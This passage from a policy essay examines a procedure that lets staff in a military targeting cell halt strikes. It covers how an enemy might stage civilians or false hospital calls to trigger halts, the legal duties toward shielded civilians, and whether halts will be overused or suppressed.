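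That protection would cover some people who deserve blame. A reviewer who recognised the school and said nothing because her shift was nearly over should have to answer for it. The order could exclude people who knew a target was wrong, but that would give staff a reason never to admit what they had noticed. The cell needs those admissions to learn from its seeded tests, so it should at least keep anything people say after an exercise out of disciplinary files.

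### An enemy who learns the rules

If the garrison at the port learns that a queue of civilians will stop a strike, it could park food trucks outside the warehouse every morning. It could also leave a few dozen switched-on phones inside, or post pictures of children at the gate, to mislead software that searches phone locations and social media. All of this would cost much less than an air-defence missile.

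Armed groups and states already use protected places in this way. In July 2014 the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees found about 20 rockets in one of its vacant schools in Gaza. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq parked two fighter aircraft beside the ancient temple at Ur. The Pentagon later told Congress that commanders decided not to attack them, partly out of respect for the temple and partly because the aircraft had no runway or servicing equipment nearby and were effectively out of action.

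Hiding weapons often has drawbacks of this kind. Missile parts in a school basement are harder to reach and move than parts in a depot, and launching from the school reveals that it has a military use. The enemy would also gain less when targets are fleeting, because under the model procedure an analyst can warn about those strikes but not halt them. Still, it could gain a lot from delaying strikes on depots if it used the extra day to empty them.

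An enemy can stage some grounds for a halt much more easily than others. Signs of civilians are probably the easiest, followed by a conflicting source, since sending a false radio message takes almost no effort. Making evidence go out of date is harder, because the enemy would have to block new images with smoke or hide the site for weeks. The enemy has no obvious way to make the software nominate a target without giving an explanation.

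If the civilians at a target are real rather than decoys, a halt is correct even if the enemy put them there to cause it. Under Additional Protocol I, a side that uses civilians as shields breaks the law, but the attacker must still take precautions to protect them. A hospital used for acts harmful to the opposing side can lose its protection, but normally only after a warning that sets a reasonable time limit and goes unheeded. That leaves time to halt the strike while somebody checks.

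Sometimes an enemy may want the strike to go ahead. In Mosul in March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two Islamic State snipers brought down a building and killed at least 105 civilians. Military investigators concluded that the group had placed explosives in the building, which some residents disputed. If the investigators were right, a halt would have thwarted the group's plan.

One sign of staging is that civilians repeatedly appear at valuable military sites just after aircraft take off and leave when the aircraft do. Another is a sudden run of halts for the same reason in one area. The responder can keep a drone over the site and wait, as the cell did in the warehouse example. But this occupies drones, and an enemy could stage scenes at several sites to occupy them all.

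Armed forces can also keep some details secret. They could publish that old evidence is a ground for a halt but withhold the 30-day limit, the search radius and how long a halt usually lasts. Everyone in the cell would still need to know these details, so some would leak, and the enemy could work out others by noticing which expected strikes didn't happen.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if leaders loosen the limits. The inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress should therefore see the actual figures and every change to them.

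The false telephone call from a hospital is easier to deal with. Headquarters could agree on numbers and code words with hospitals and aid groups in advance, then ring back to confirm. A small clinic might not be on that list, so an unverified call should still prompt a quick check. A false call would then delay the crew by a few minutes, which could be serious for troops under fire, but the same delay could save patients if the call is real.

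### Too many halts or too few

In most settings, people seem more likely to stay silent than to misuse a halt right. The Richmond workers held back when it mattered most, and those in the RAD Group survey let most unsafe acts pass. In focus groups for Arbetsmiljöverket, Swedish union participants said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues discourages people from becoming safety representatives, and that people in insecure jobs worry because others can see the role as troublesome. An analyst would have much less support than these representatives, who are backed by a union and a national law.

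The Swedish figures don't prove that a targeting cell would get few needless halts. Sweden gives the power to appointed representatives and reserves it for immediate and serious danger, whereas the model procedure gives it to everyone in the cell and accepts almost any doubt. Overuse is probably most likely in the weeks after a strike like the one at Minab, when everybody would be afraid of failing to spot another school, or in a war that many of the staff opposed.

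A commander may misjudge whether a strike cell halts too often or too rarely, because the log records every needless halt and the strike it delayed but not the doubts people kept to themselves. Commanders will therefore be tempted to tighten the rules on halting as soon as halts become annoying.

Over-use is also easier to correct than silence. A commander can add a review desk, stop accepting a reason for halting that the enemy keeps staging, or take the right away from a person who has clearly abused it. Getting frightened people to speak again takes much longer, as Ford found with its andon cord. Before restricting the right for everyone, a commander should run a seeded test to see whether the extra halts are catching wrong targets.
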